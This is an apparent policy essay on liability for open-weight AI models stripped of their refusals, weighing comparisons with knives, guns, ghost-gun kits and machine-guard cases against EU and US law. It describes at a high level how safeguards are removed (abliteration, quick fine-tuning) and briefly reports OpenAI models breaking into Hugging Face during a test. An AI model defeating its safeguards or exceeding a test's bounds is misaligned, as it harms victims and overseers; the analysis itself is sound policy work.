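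Some hosted services have no guardrails because their owners sell the abuse. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier audit of 20 websites that charge for turning an uploaded photograph into a sexual image. Wang and colleagues found two companies that ran 3,930 of the tailored models for paying customers or developers. These operators could stop immediately, but they probably won't without outside pressure.

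### Where intervention can still work

Developers can't withdraw the image models that people already have. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally infeasible to stop models that run on phones and laptops from spreading, and expected people to keep misusing old ones even if every future model had strong safeguards. Two older versions of Stable Diffusion still had about five million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues did their study.

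New releases can still add risk. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and by December 44.3% of the new Flux add-ons there depicted real people. Video generation has improved more recently, so developers of video models have more harm to prevent than developers of another still-image model.

Hosts can block or remove tailored models, even though they can't recall the general ones. Civitai says it blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. The site was slower to act on models of real adults. Its rules covered the pictures on its pages but not models of real people until May 2025, when it removed them.

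Many of the models moved elsewhere. The day after Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, Wang and colleagues saw a mass migration to an archive site with no content policy. About 12% of the models in their study were still reachable after the original host banned them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief spike in model sharing on 4chan two months after the May removal, and treats it as possible displacement. A few accounts also copied much of Civitai's celebrity collection to Hugging Face. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list, the company removed some of the models but did not ban the main uploaders.

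The ban probably still helped. Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people across eight sites in 2026, compared with more than 34,000 on Civitai alone at the end of 2024. Their keyword search would have missed many, so the real fall is smaller than those numbers suggest. But casual users, who make up much of the demand for these models, now have to look harder. Hosts could reduce the supply further by banning the few accounts that upload the most and by sharing lists of removed files.

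App stores and payment firms can limit access for people who would rather pay for a service than run a model themselves. A store can refuse an app that undresses people in photographs, and a card company can stop serving a website selling the same service. Wang and colleagues traced one group of 668 models to a business that had completed 914 paid commissions and so depended on a way to collect money. Payment firms have less influence over 4chan, where people make the images for free, and over sellers who ask for cryptocurrency, as one seller of abuse videos quoted by the IWF did.

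Image-sharing platforms can remove a picture whichever model made it. The non-profit Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across several platforms. In Britain, under-18s can use Report Remove. The service received 420 reports of apparently faked sexual images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Those figures include images that people edited without AI. Removal limits how far a picture spreads, but it comes late for someone whose classmates have already seen it. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims and the images had circulated on WhatsApp and Telegram.

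## How far the comparison with knives and guns holds

Hartford tells his readers that they are as responsible for a model's output as for what they do with a knife, a car or a lighter. Gun manufacturers made much the same argument when Mexico sued several of them over cartel violence. According to the US Congressional Research Service, they said that knowing a small share of buyers would commit crimes did not make them accomplices, any more than it would the makers of products "from kitchen knives to baseball bats to sports cars". For the comparison to show that only the user is responsible, a model without guardrails must resemble these objects, and their suppliers must bear no responsibility when someone misuses them.

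### Six features compared

| Feature | Kitchen knife | Gun | Unguarded language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Cooking | Hunting, sport, self-defence | Writing, coding, research |
| Worst harm one user can do | Usually a few deaths | Dozens of deaths | Depends on the model's abilities |
| Help with planning | None | None | Instructions, sometimes encouragement |
| Cost of another copy | The price of a knife | The price of a gun | Almost nothing |
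| Tracing after misuse | Rarely possible | Serial numbers and sales records | Rarely possible |
| Withdrawal | Police can seize it | Police can seize it | Other copies remain |

Most of what a model can do is harmless, which supports the comparison. But someone who removes a model's refusals also has to show that removing them is useful. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), a case about a factory accident, the New York Court of Appeals remarked that knives "must by their very nature be dangerous in order to be functional". A model that declines some requests still does most of what people want from it, whereas a knife that can't cut is useless. The comparison is closer for a novelist or a security tester, because refusals can block their work.

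The comparison also holds for now for the worst harm one user can do, at least with language models. In laboratory trials, models gave beginners modest help at best, though those models are now old. The leading open-weight models still fail at most hard hacking challenges. But open-weight models keep improving, while kitchen knives stay about the same. Governments already control explosives and dangerous pathogens far more tightly than knives, and they regulate suppliers as well as users. If models without guardrails became that destructive, knives would be the wrong comparison.

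Models can already help with planning, which counts against the comparison with knives and guns. A shop that sells a burglar a screwdriver is in a different position from someone who explains how to open a particular lock and suggests another method when the first one fails. Unlike a knife or a gun, a model can give both kinds of help, and Hunter worries that it may also encourage the burglar. How much this matters depends on what the user already knows, but it will matter more as models get better at diagnosing mistakes.

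Copying a model costs almost nothing, however capable it is. A gun factory has to make and ship each gun, so a government can regulate supply by licensing a limited number of businesses. But one person can make a modified model available worldwide with a single upload, and volunteers then publish more copies.

Guns are easier to trace than AI models or most kitchen knives. Licensed American gunmakers must mark each gun with a serial number, and dealers keep records of sales. The Congressional Research Service reports that between 2019 and 2024 the ATF, the federal agency that regulates firearms, traced 52.9% of the American-sourced guns that it examined from Mexico to a US purchaser. Tracing seldom leads straight to the criminal, since the known first buyer still had the gun at the time of the crime in only 0.1% of cases between 2017 and 2021. But it can lead investigators to a dealer who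 sells carelessly. A fraudulent email normally contains nothing that identifies the model used to write it or the account that published that model. Most kitchen knives are just as hard to trace, and people accept this because a knife can do only limited harm.

Makers rarely get knives or guns back from buyers, but police can take a weapon from a dangerous person, who then has to find another. Someone who loses a laptop with an unguarded model on it can download the same file again. This hardly matters for a weak model, but it would be the most important difference in the table if a model turned out to be much more dangerous than its developer expected.

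### Duties that come with knives, cars and guns

For all three of Hartford's objects, someone other than the user has legal duties. In England and Wales, a shop commits an offence if it sells a kitchen knife to anyone under 18. American safety rules require manufacturers to make disposable lighters hard for small children to light. Carmakers have to meet safety standards and recall faulty cars.

Gun sellers have more duties than any of these. In the United States they need a federal licence and must run background checks, record their sales and make sure the guns carry serial numbers, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

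These duties cover whom the seller supplies and the condition of the goods. They don't make the seller answerable for every stabbing or shooting. A shop that sells a knife to a child has done wrong, and the child's later choice to stab someone doesn't change that. So a person can accept Hartford's comparison in full and still think that modifiers and hosts owe some care.

### The law that shields gun makers

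In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 shops and four distributors, arguing that the industry had created a public nuisance that cost its police, fire department and public hospital money. Other cities brought similar cases. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. Its text in the U.S. Code bars civil suits against makers and sellers of guns over harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of the weapon. There are six exceptions, which allow:

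1. suits against a supplier convicted of transferring a gun for use in a serious crime;
2. suits against a seller for negligent entrustment (supplying a person who the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use the gun dangerously) or for negligence per se (breaking a law meant to prevent that kind of harm);
3. suits against a maker or seller who knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if this was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a close enough cause for the law to count;
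4. suits for breach of contract or warranty;
5. suits over injuries that result directly from a defect in the gun;
6. enforcement actions by the Attorney General.

Everytown Law's *V. Negligence Per Se Exception*, a guide from a gun-control group's legal arm, notes that the second exception applies only to sellers, not manufacturers. Under the fifth, if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, that act counts as the "sole proximate cause" of the resulting injuries, even if the gun was defective. This condition is very close to Hartford's view.

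This rule covers only firearms, ammunition and their parts, so someone who modifies an AI model can't claim the same protection by comparing the model to a gun. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who opposed the bill, objected that it gave gun companies an immunity "no other industry in America has today". The bill's sponsor, Larry Craig, thought the lawsuits defied common sense and fairness.

The shield also has gaps, and the largest so far involves advertising. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, victims' families sued the companies behind the rifle, alleging that they had promoted it for "waging war and killing human beings". The Connecticut Supreme Court let the case proceed under the third exception because the state's law against unfair trade practices could apply to gun marketing. The families settled with the manufacturer, Remington, for $73 million in 2022. Federal appeals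 courts have read the exception more narrowly and refused to let cities and victims rely on public nuisance laws. A discussion draft from the Office of Senator Curtis (2026) would tie the exception to a list of gun and export statutes and their state equivalents, which would probably block suits like the one the Sandy Hook families brought.

The Sandy Hook case suggests that how a supplier describes a product can matter as much as the product. Two people who modify a model might publish identical files, one describing them as an assistant for novelists and the other as a tool for fraud, and only the second would have encouraged a crime.

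### What counts as helping a criminal

Mexico also relied on the third exception, arguing that the gunmakers had aided dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* on June 5, 2025. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion.

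Kagan accepted that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But to aid a crime, a company has to take part in it and want it to succeed. She illustrated this rule with two earlier cases. In the 1943 case *Direct Sales*, a mail-order pharmacy supplied a small-town doctor with 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his biggest orders, although officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld its conviction. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued social media companies because the group's supporters had used their sites. The Court dismissed the case because the companies had treated those users like everyone else and "at most allegedly stood back and watched".

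Mexico's complaint looked more like the second case. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors on equal terms, and Mexico did not identify the rogue dealers or any particular illegal sale. Mexico also complained that criminals could remove the guns' serial numbers. Kagan answered that federal law didn't require permanent serial numbers and that failing to provide them was not joining in the crime. The serial number complaint resembles the demand that developers build refusals that modifiers can't remove. The answer would probably be the same if someone accused a developer of aiding a crime on that ground alone.

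A modifier who posts a general-purpose model without guardrails for anyone to download is likewise closer to the social media companies than to the pharmacy. Someone who is paid to train an image model on one woman's photographs, knowing that the customer wants sexual pictures of her, is closer to the pharmacy. So is a host that sees from a customer's requests that the customer is running a fraud and offers a discount for more use.

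The ruling supports Hartford less than it seems to, because it concerns only what makes a company an accomplice. As the Volokh Conspiracy notes, Mexico had to argue that the manufacturers aided crimes because the 2005 law stops plaintiffs from winning on negligence alone, so the Court never considered whether the manufacturers had been careless. Someone suing a model's developer or modifier would not face that barrier, but would still have to prove carelessness and show that it caused the harm. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed that Congress wanted legislatures, not courts, to decide the gun industry's duties. That reasoning leaves lawmakers free to impose duties.

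### Kits that people can readily convert

Removing refusals is quick, so someone has to decide whether to treat an open-weight model as the guarded product its developer published or as the unguarded one it can become. American gun law has faced a similar problem. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers weapons that can fire or "may readily be converted" to fire. Companies had been selling kits of unfinished parts, without background checks or serial numbers, which buyers made into guns at home. In 2022 the ATF extended its definition of a firearm to such kits. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

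Under the ATF's rule, a conversion is "readily" done if it is reasonably efficient, quick and easy, given the expertise, equipment, parts and expense it requires. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) gave the example of the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which a person can turn into a pistol in about 20 minutes with common tools. Financial Times journalists removed a Meta model's guardrails in less than half that time, without specialist hardware. A regulator who applied this test to open-weight models would therefore assess most of them as if their guardrails had already been removed, as Tse and colleagues want developers to do.

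The rule excludes unformed blocks of metal and other raw materials not yet recognisable as gun parts. A model whose developer has thoroughly filtered dangerous biology out of its training data is a little like that block of metal, since someone has to add the missing ability before the model is dangerous. The resemblance may be slight, though, because Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker who already has suitable text would need little computing to add it.

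The parallel is weakest when it comes to intended purpose. The majority reasoned that people call an unfinished object a weapon when its intended function is obvious, and the kit's name left little doubt about its function. Developers mostly publish open-weight models as assistants, and an unguarded copy is still mainly an assistant. The majority also left open whether the law covers kits that take more work to finish, and it was interpreting a federal statute about guns. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, denied that a kit of parts was a weapon, and a developer could make a similar argument about a model that still refuses harmful requests.

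The ruling allowed the ATF to hold kit sellers to the same duties as other gun sellers. It did not ban kits or make their sellers liable for what buyers did with the finished guns. The same approach to models would require developers to take precautions before release and hold the user, not the developer, responsible for crimes committed with them.

### Files for printing guns

A gun kit is still a physical object that a seller can refuse to ship. The disputes over printable guns are closer to the case of model weights because they concern files. In 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed published designs for a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. The State Department told it to take them down, saying that posting them online might amount to exporting arms without a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies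 stayed available elsewhere.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the First Amendment protected its gun files as speech. An appeals court refused to suspend the export rules while the case continued, without deciding whether the argument was right. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the group publish the files. Several states then sued, and a federal judge blocked the release. Rules that took effect in 2020 gave the Commerce Department control over posting gun files that are ready to print.

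Acting against one publisher did not retrieve the files, and it would not retrieve an unguarded model either. It did keep the best-known source offline for long periods, which may have put off people who were only curious. A government can also try to regulate publication itself, as in these cases, but it may then have to defend the rule against a free-speech claim.

Model weights differ from gun files in ways that help both sides. A gun file has one main use and weights have many, so a publisher of weights has a much better claim to be serving the public. But a gun file is useless until someone prints and assembles the parts, whereas a model can write a fraudulent message as soon as someone loads it. It is also harder to describe billions of numbers as their publisher's speech, although the text they produce looks like speech.

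### When someone removes the guard from a machine

Knives and guns lack a feature central to this dispute, a safety device that someone else removes after the sale. Courts have dealt with such removals for decades in cases about factory and farm machines.

In *Robinson*, a 17-year-old was operating a machine that pressed hot plastic between two plates. A gate covered the plates, and the machine would not run while the gate was open. His employer wanted to mould beads onto a continuous cord, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. The worker's hand went through the hole, and the plates closed on it. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, already knew about the practice. Its representatives had seen two machines with the same hole at the factory, and it had complained to the employer by letter.

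The jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice and the rest on the employer. The New York Court of Appeals threw out the case against the manufacturer. It held that a manufacturer's product must be safe when sold, but that the manufacturer is not responsible if someone else then destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Judge Jacob Fuchsberg dissented, noting that changes costing between $200 and $500 would have made the $28,000 machine safe for beads. He compared the sale to handing a loaded gun to a child.

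By the majority's reasoning, a developer can know that modifiers will remove its model's refusals within days and still not be liable for a design defect. This is a serious problem for the argument that foreseeing misuse creates responsibility. But the ruling does not help modifiers, because the judges blamed the employer who cut the hole. The knife comparison has no one in the employer's position, since nobody usually alters a knife between the shop and the kitchen.

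The rule can also leave a victim with no one to sue. Workers' compensation law barred the injured worker from suing his employer. Someone harmed through an unguarded model may be unable to sue the person who modified it, if that person used an anonymous account.

The New York Court of Appeals later limited the manufacturer's protection in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). A 16-year-old had lost an arm after her jacket caught in a post-hole digger. The digger's owner had removed its plastic shield, which had broken after a few years of hitting the ground. The jury awarded about $8.8 million and assigned 67% of the fault to the companies that made, distributed and sold the digger. The court upheld the verdict because the jury could reasonably find that the shield was badly designed. The owner had removed a shield destroyed by ordinary use, rather than cutting through a working one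 to suit himself.

Refusals can fail in both ways. Abliteration is like the hole in the gate, because someone deliberately defeats a working safeguard. But Özcan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes can weaken its refusals by accident, which is more like the broken shield. A developer that invites customers to fine-tune its model without checking whether this weakens its refusals is in a weaker position than Reed-Prentice was.

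The injured girl's expert also named a better design, a steel shield that would have lasted as long as the machine. Someone making a similar claim about a model would need to name a better design too. Nobody has found refusals that reliably withstand tampering, so the most likely candidate is filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which O'Brien and colleagues did for biology with few drawbacks.

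New York recognises another exception, for a product deliberately made to permit or encourage use without its safety feature (*Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc*, New York Appellate Division). Developers of open-weight models do encourage people to change them, though rarely to remove the refusals. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the exception covers these models.

*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) concerned what a manufacturer owes users even when its design is sound. A worker lost his hand and forearm in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard, and the grinder had no warning about using it without one. According to Pfotenhauer's *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, the jury found the employer 95% liable and Hobart, the manufacturer, 5% liable, and it assigned a third of the total responsibility to the worker. Hobart argued that it was not liable under *Robinson*.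 According to an extract on vLex, the New York Court of Appeals was "not persuaded" that a modification always rules out a claim for failure to warn. A warning label costs far less than a machine that nobody can tamper with. The New York Appellate Division's *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc* (1999) explains that Hobart had a duty to warn because it had learned that users were routinely removing the guards.

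Developers of open-weight models have that knowledge too. A warning would help a company that fine-tunes a model for its customers without realising that this may have weakened the refusals, or a parent who finds an "uncensored" assistant on a family computer. It would not protect the victim of a scam, who never sees the model, and it would only give the scammer information they wanted. The machine cases involved accidents to people who might have heeded a label, whereas much of the harm people fear from unguarded models is deliberate.

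These are also rulings from one state about physical machines. In his dissent, Fuchsberg cited courts in New Jersey, California and Michigan that he thought supported giving more weight to foreseeable misuse.

### Search engines, libraries and security tools

Weidmann prefers to compare a model to a search engine. This comparison assumes that a model only finds information that is already available. The trials with novices are consistent with that assumption for laboratory work, but not for computer-based tasks, where people with a model did far better than people with only the internet.

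Comparing a model to a library assumes that reading is harmless and that people should be free to read unobserved. The comparison fits a model on a private computer better than a comparison with a search engine does, because no company logs the questions, and a widely sold book is as hard to recall as a set of weights. It also fits Weidmann's later concern with freedom of thought. But a book has an author who chose its words, and it can't adapt them to a reader who is stuck. The comparison is strongest for curiosity and fiction, and weakest when a user works through a plan with the model step by step.

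Security-testing software is the closest comparison for AI models used in hacking. Criminals break into systems with the same programs that testers use with the owner's permission. The comparison assumes that attackers and defenders need the same abilities and that defenders gain at least as much from wide access as attackers do. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July intrusion is some evidence for this. But wide access gives the victims of fake sexual images no such defence, and Amodei doubts that it would favour defenders in biology.

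Even for hacking, the comparison doesn't place all the responsibility on the user. Some companies that sell security-testing software check who their customers are before supplying it, and OpenAI's programme for approved security teams works similarly. Someone who posts a modified model for anonymous download can't make such checks.

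## How law and platform rules divide responsibility

Makers of guns, cars and machines owe some duties to people who never bought their products. AI law has begun to create similar duties, mostly for large developers and for anyone who supplies tools that make sexual images of real people. People who modify models to remove their refusals, and the sites that host the modified models, owe much less.

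dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a post by the software developer Dries Buytaert, offers a simple standard for judging this arrangement: each rule should apply to whoever controls the decision it concerns. Buytaert would stop a developer from publishing weights only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Control isn't quite enough by itself, though, because a party also has to know, or be able to find out, that something is wrong.

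### Developers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the organisation that developed it and put it on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it both took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion weights takes about that much computing, so the rules cover most of the small models that people alter at home.

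A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. None of the five duties requires a provider to test for dangerous abilities, so the exemption has little effect on the risks from unguarded models.

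The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack, even if they publish the weights. Unless the Commission steps in, a model can use a hundred times as much computing as the smallest one covered before its developer has these duties.

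The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market, but such an order would not affect copies people have already downloaded. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

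These rules bind providers wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Alibaba and Moonshot AI therefore have the same duties as Mistral AI when they supply the European market. Collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be harder.

### What licences can do

The open-source exemption also depends on the licence, which must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for access, allows only research use, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. The European Commission does let exempt developers forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and treat everyone alike.

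Such a ban is hard to enforce against the people it is aimed at. A fraud victim is not a party to the licence, so only the developer can act on a breach, and it seldom learns of one. Someone who modifies a model under an anonymous account also has little to fear from a lawsuit. Some developers don't try to limit use at all. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model as long as they keep the copyright notice.

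Licences have more force against identifiable businesses. If a developer's terms forbade removing a model's refusals, a company selling an unguarded copy would risk a lawsuit, and its cloud supplier would have a reason to drop it. But the developer would have to enforce the terms, and many developers of open-weight models may not want to, because they gain from wide use.

### Product liability in Europe from December 9

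The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable if a victim proves that its product was defective and caused the damage, even if no one was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

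The European Union's directive counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Giving software away doesn't by itself make the activity non-commercial, so the directive may cover a company that publishes weights to attract cloud customers, though it probably doesn't cover a university laboratory that publishes them. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, information and "mere source code" are not products. Courts will have to decide whether a file of weights is software or information.

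Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking account of foreseeable use and some foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer is excused if the defect probably arose after release, so a developer will say that its model's refusals worked on the day it was published. But this defence does not apply if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, and "control" includes consenting to changes that other people make. An open licence permits others to modify the model, so a victim could argue that the developer consented to the removal of its refusals.

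The developer could reply that permission to adapt a model doesn't include permission to make it dangerous. It could also cite a recital under which a manufacturer doesn't consent to added components merely by making them technically possible or failing to prohibit them. Both readings are plausible, and no court has yet had to choose between them.

Two other provisions weigh against holding only the user responsible. A manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party's act contributed to the damage. No contract term can limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person, so a disclaimer like Hartford's would not protect a modifier who came under the directive.

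However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Financial loss and invasion of privacy don't count by themselves. The directive could therefore help the family of someone who died by suicide after a companion chatbot encouraged it. It would rarely help a fraud victim, and it would help the subject of a fake sexual image only if they suffered a medically recognised psychological injury.

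### Developers in American law

In the United States, a victim would usually have to prove negligence: that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that this is difficult for AI because nobody has settled what reasonable care in training or testing a leading model consists of, and because the developer holds most of the evidence. He was writing about a closed laboratory's accident. With downloaded weights, the most useful evidence may be on the user's computer or may not exist.

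The standard of care is becoming a little clearer. OpenAI has published worst-case tests of a modified gpt-oss, so a victim of another open model could ask why its developer ran none. Foreseeability is also getting easier to prove. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that showing an AI break-in could have been anticipated "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). The same reasoning applies to the removal of refusals, which routinely happens within days. But foreseeing a change doesn't settle whether a developer is liable, as the New York machine cases show.

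Calo thinks a criminal case against a developer is unlikely to succeed, because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness. A developer that publishes a general assistant knows that somebody will misuse it, but not who, when or for what.

State laws on the most advanced models add reporting duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It requires the largest of them to publish a safety framework, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. These laws also apply to open-weight models, but they don't give victims of misuse a new way to claim compensation. Developers often can't report incidents involving downloaded models because they can't see how those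 models are used.

Some people want the federal government to go further. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. But the White House has left American open-weight models out of its voluntary review.

### Liability without proof of carelessness

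Gabriel Weil, of the University of Houston, wants to remove the need to prove that an AI developer was careless. American courts already do without that proof for activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. Whoever carries out the activity pays for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. Weil puts the development of leading AI models in this category. He points out that OpenAI had written rules for its models, trained them to follow those rules and isolated the test, and that the models still broke into Hugging Face.

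Weil also addresses harms larger than a developer can pay for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 billion takes a 1% risk each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. Liability gives it a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the harm. Weil would require developers to carry insurance. For risks too large to insure, he would have courts award extra damages after smaller accidents, in proportion to the disaster the developer had risked.

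As Weil describes them, bills in Rhode Island and New York would make developers liable for some harms, however careful they had been. The bills apply when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and neither the user nor any intermediary that altered the model intended the conduct or was negligent. This would help someone harmed by an assistant that misbehaved on its own, but it would not make the original developer liable in most cases of misuse, because the user intends the harm, as in fraud. The developer could also avoid liability if someone who modified the model was negligent, even if nobody can find that person.

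Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, applies the same legal category to different parties. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could be "jointly and severally" liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. This suits hosting companies, because they can add filters and check customers. When a model runs on a home computer, there is no hosting company, so only the user would be liable.

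Porcaro acknowledges the main legal objection, which is that courts have traditionally reserved this category for risks of physical harm, not stolen money or data. He thinks they might extend it, particularly where a cyberattack causes physical damage, and that state legislatures could act without waiting for them. Another difficulty is that courts usually consider whether an activity is in common use. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, but very few organisations train the leading ones, which favours applying the rule to developers rather than users.

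Strict liability also fits open weights less well than it fits a laboratory accident. OpenAI chose and ran the test that went wrong, whereas the developer of an open model would pay for what strangers chose to do with it. A company that earns nothing from a downloaded copy couldn't spread that cost over its customers, and it might stop publishing weights. People who think open release is too dangerous would count that in the rule's favour. But a developer beyond the reach of American courts would carry on, so the rule could push only the most cautious developers out of the market.

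### Export controls

Governments can also try to stop weights from reaching foreigners. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but not those of open models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Trump administration dropped that rule a few months later.

Lawfare reports that the June 2026 order to Anthropic was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one. The order's legal basis is unsettled because it is unclear whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

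Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish. For open weights, those chokepoints are the period before publication and the supply of chips. A licence requirement would force developers to check who was downloading. Just Security says this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail and looking to the firms that provide access to models, which it says are often best placed to act.

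Export controls also can't allow guarded models while blocking unguarded ones. An order allowing a developer to publish a model abroad with its refusals in place would in effect allow the unguarded version too.

### Whether a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this applies when the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

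Removing refusals takes far less computation than this limit. A good home graphics card performs at most about 10^14 operations a second, or 6 × 10^16 in ten minutes. The lowest fallback limit is about 3.3 × 10^22, more than 500,000 times as much. Abliteration, the most common method on Hugging Face according to research reported by WXXI News, involves little or no training.

Teaching a model a dangerous subject would fall below the limit too. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the biology they had filtered out, the extra training took roughly 0.05% as much computing as the original training. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it presents this as support for innovation.

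The amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous a change to a model is, though it is a sensible measure of how much the model has learned. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. The Commission could decide that removing a leading model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of how much computing that took. Even then, the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which would leave out many hobbyists.

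In its guidelines, the Commission says a very large modification should create a new provider partly because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen its effect on systemic risk. Removing refusals is a small and entirely foreseeable modification, so by the same logic the developer of a model with systemic risk should include it in its own assessment. The Act may therefore do more about unguarded copies by regulating the original developer than by regulating the people who make them.

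The Product Liability Directive uses a different test. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance or purpose in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee. Removing refusals increases some risks, but OpenAI foresaw their removal from gpt-oss, so someone who modified that model could argue that the change was not substantial. A developer's careful testing might then protect the person who removed its safeguards from liability, which legislators probably did not intend.

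American law has no special category for people who modify AI models. A victim could sue a modifier for negligence, and the machine cases would not protect the modifier, because courts in those cases blamed whoever defeated the safeguard. The obstacles are practical, since the victim would have to find the modifier and prove that this particular version of the model made a difference.

### The new ban on systems that make sexual images

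The law is much stricter about sexual images. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has prohibited supplying or using an AI system to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide.

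The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make such images. It also bans supplying a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it "without requiring significant technical modification". An app for undressing people in photographs falls under the first rule, and a general image generator with weak filters, like Grok at its worst, could fall under the second.

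For open-weight image models, much depends on what "significant" means. If it refers to effort, removing a safeguard in a few minutes is not significant, and the developer has to build a sturdier one. The developer is not responsible if the word refers to effect, because turning a guarded model into an unguarded one is a highly significant change. According to the recitals, corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, for example as open source. That suggests some allowance for developers that can't update copies already in use. The ban also applies to AI systems, and a file of weights might not count as one until someone builds it into a program.

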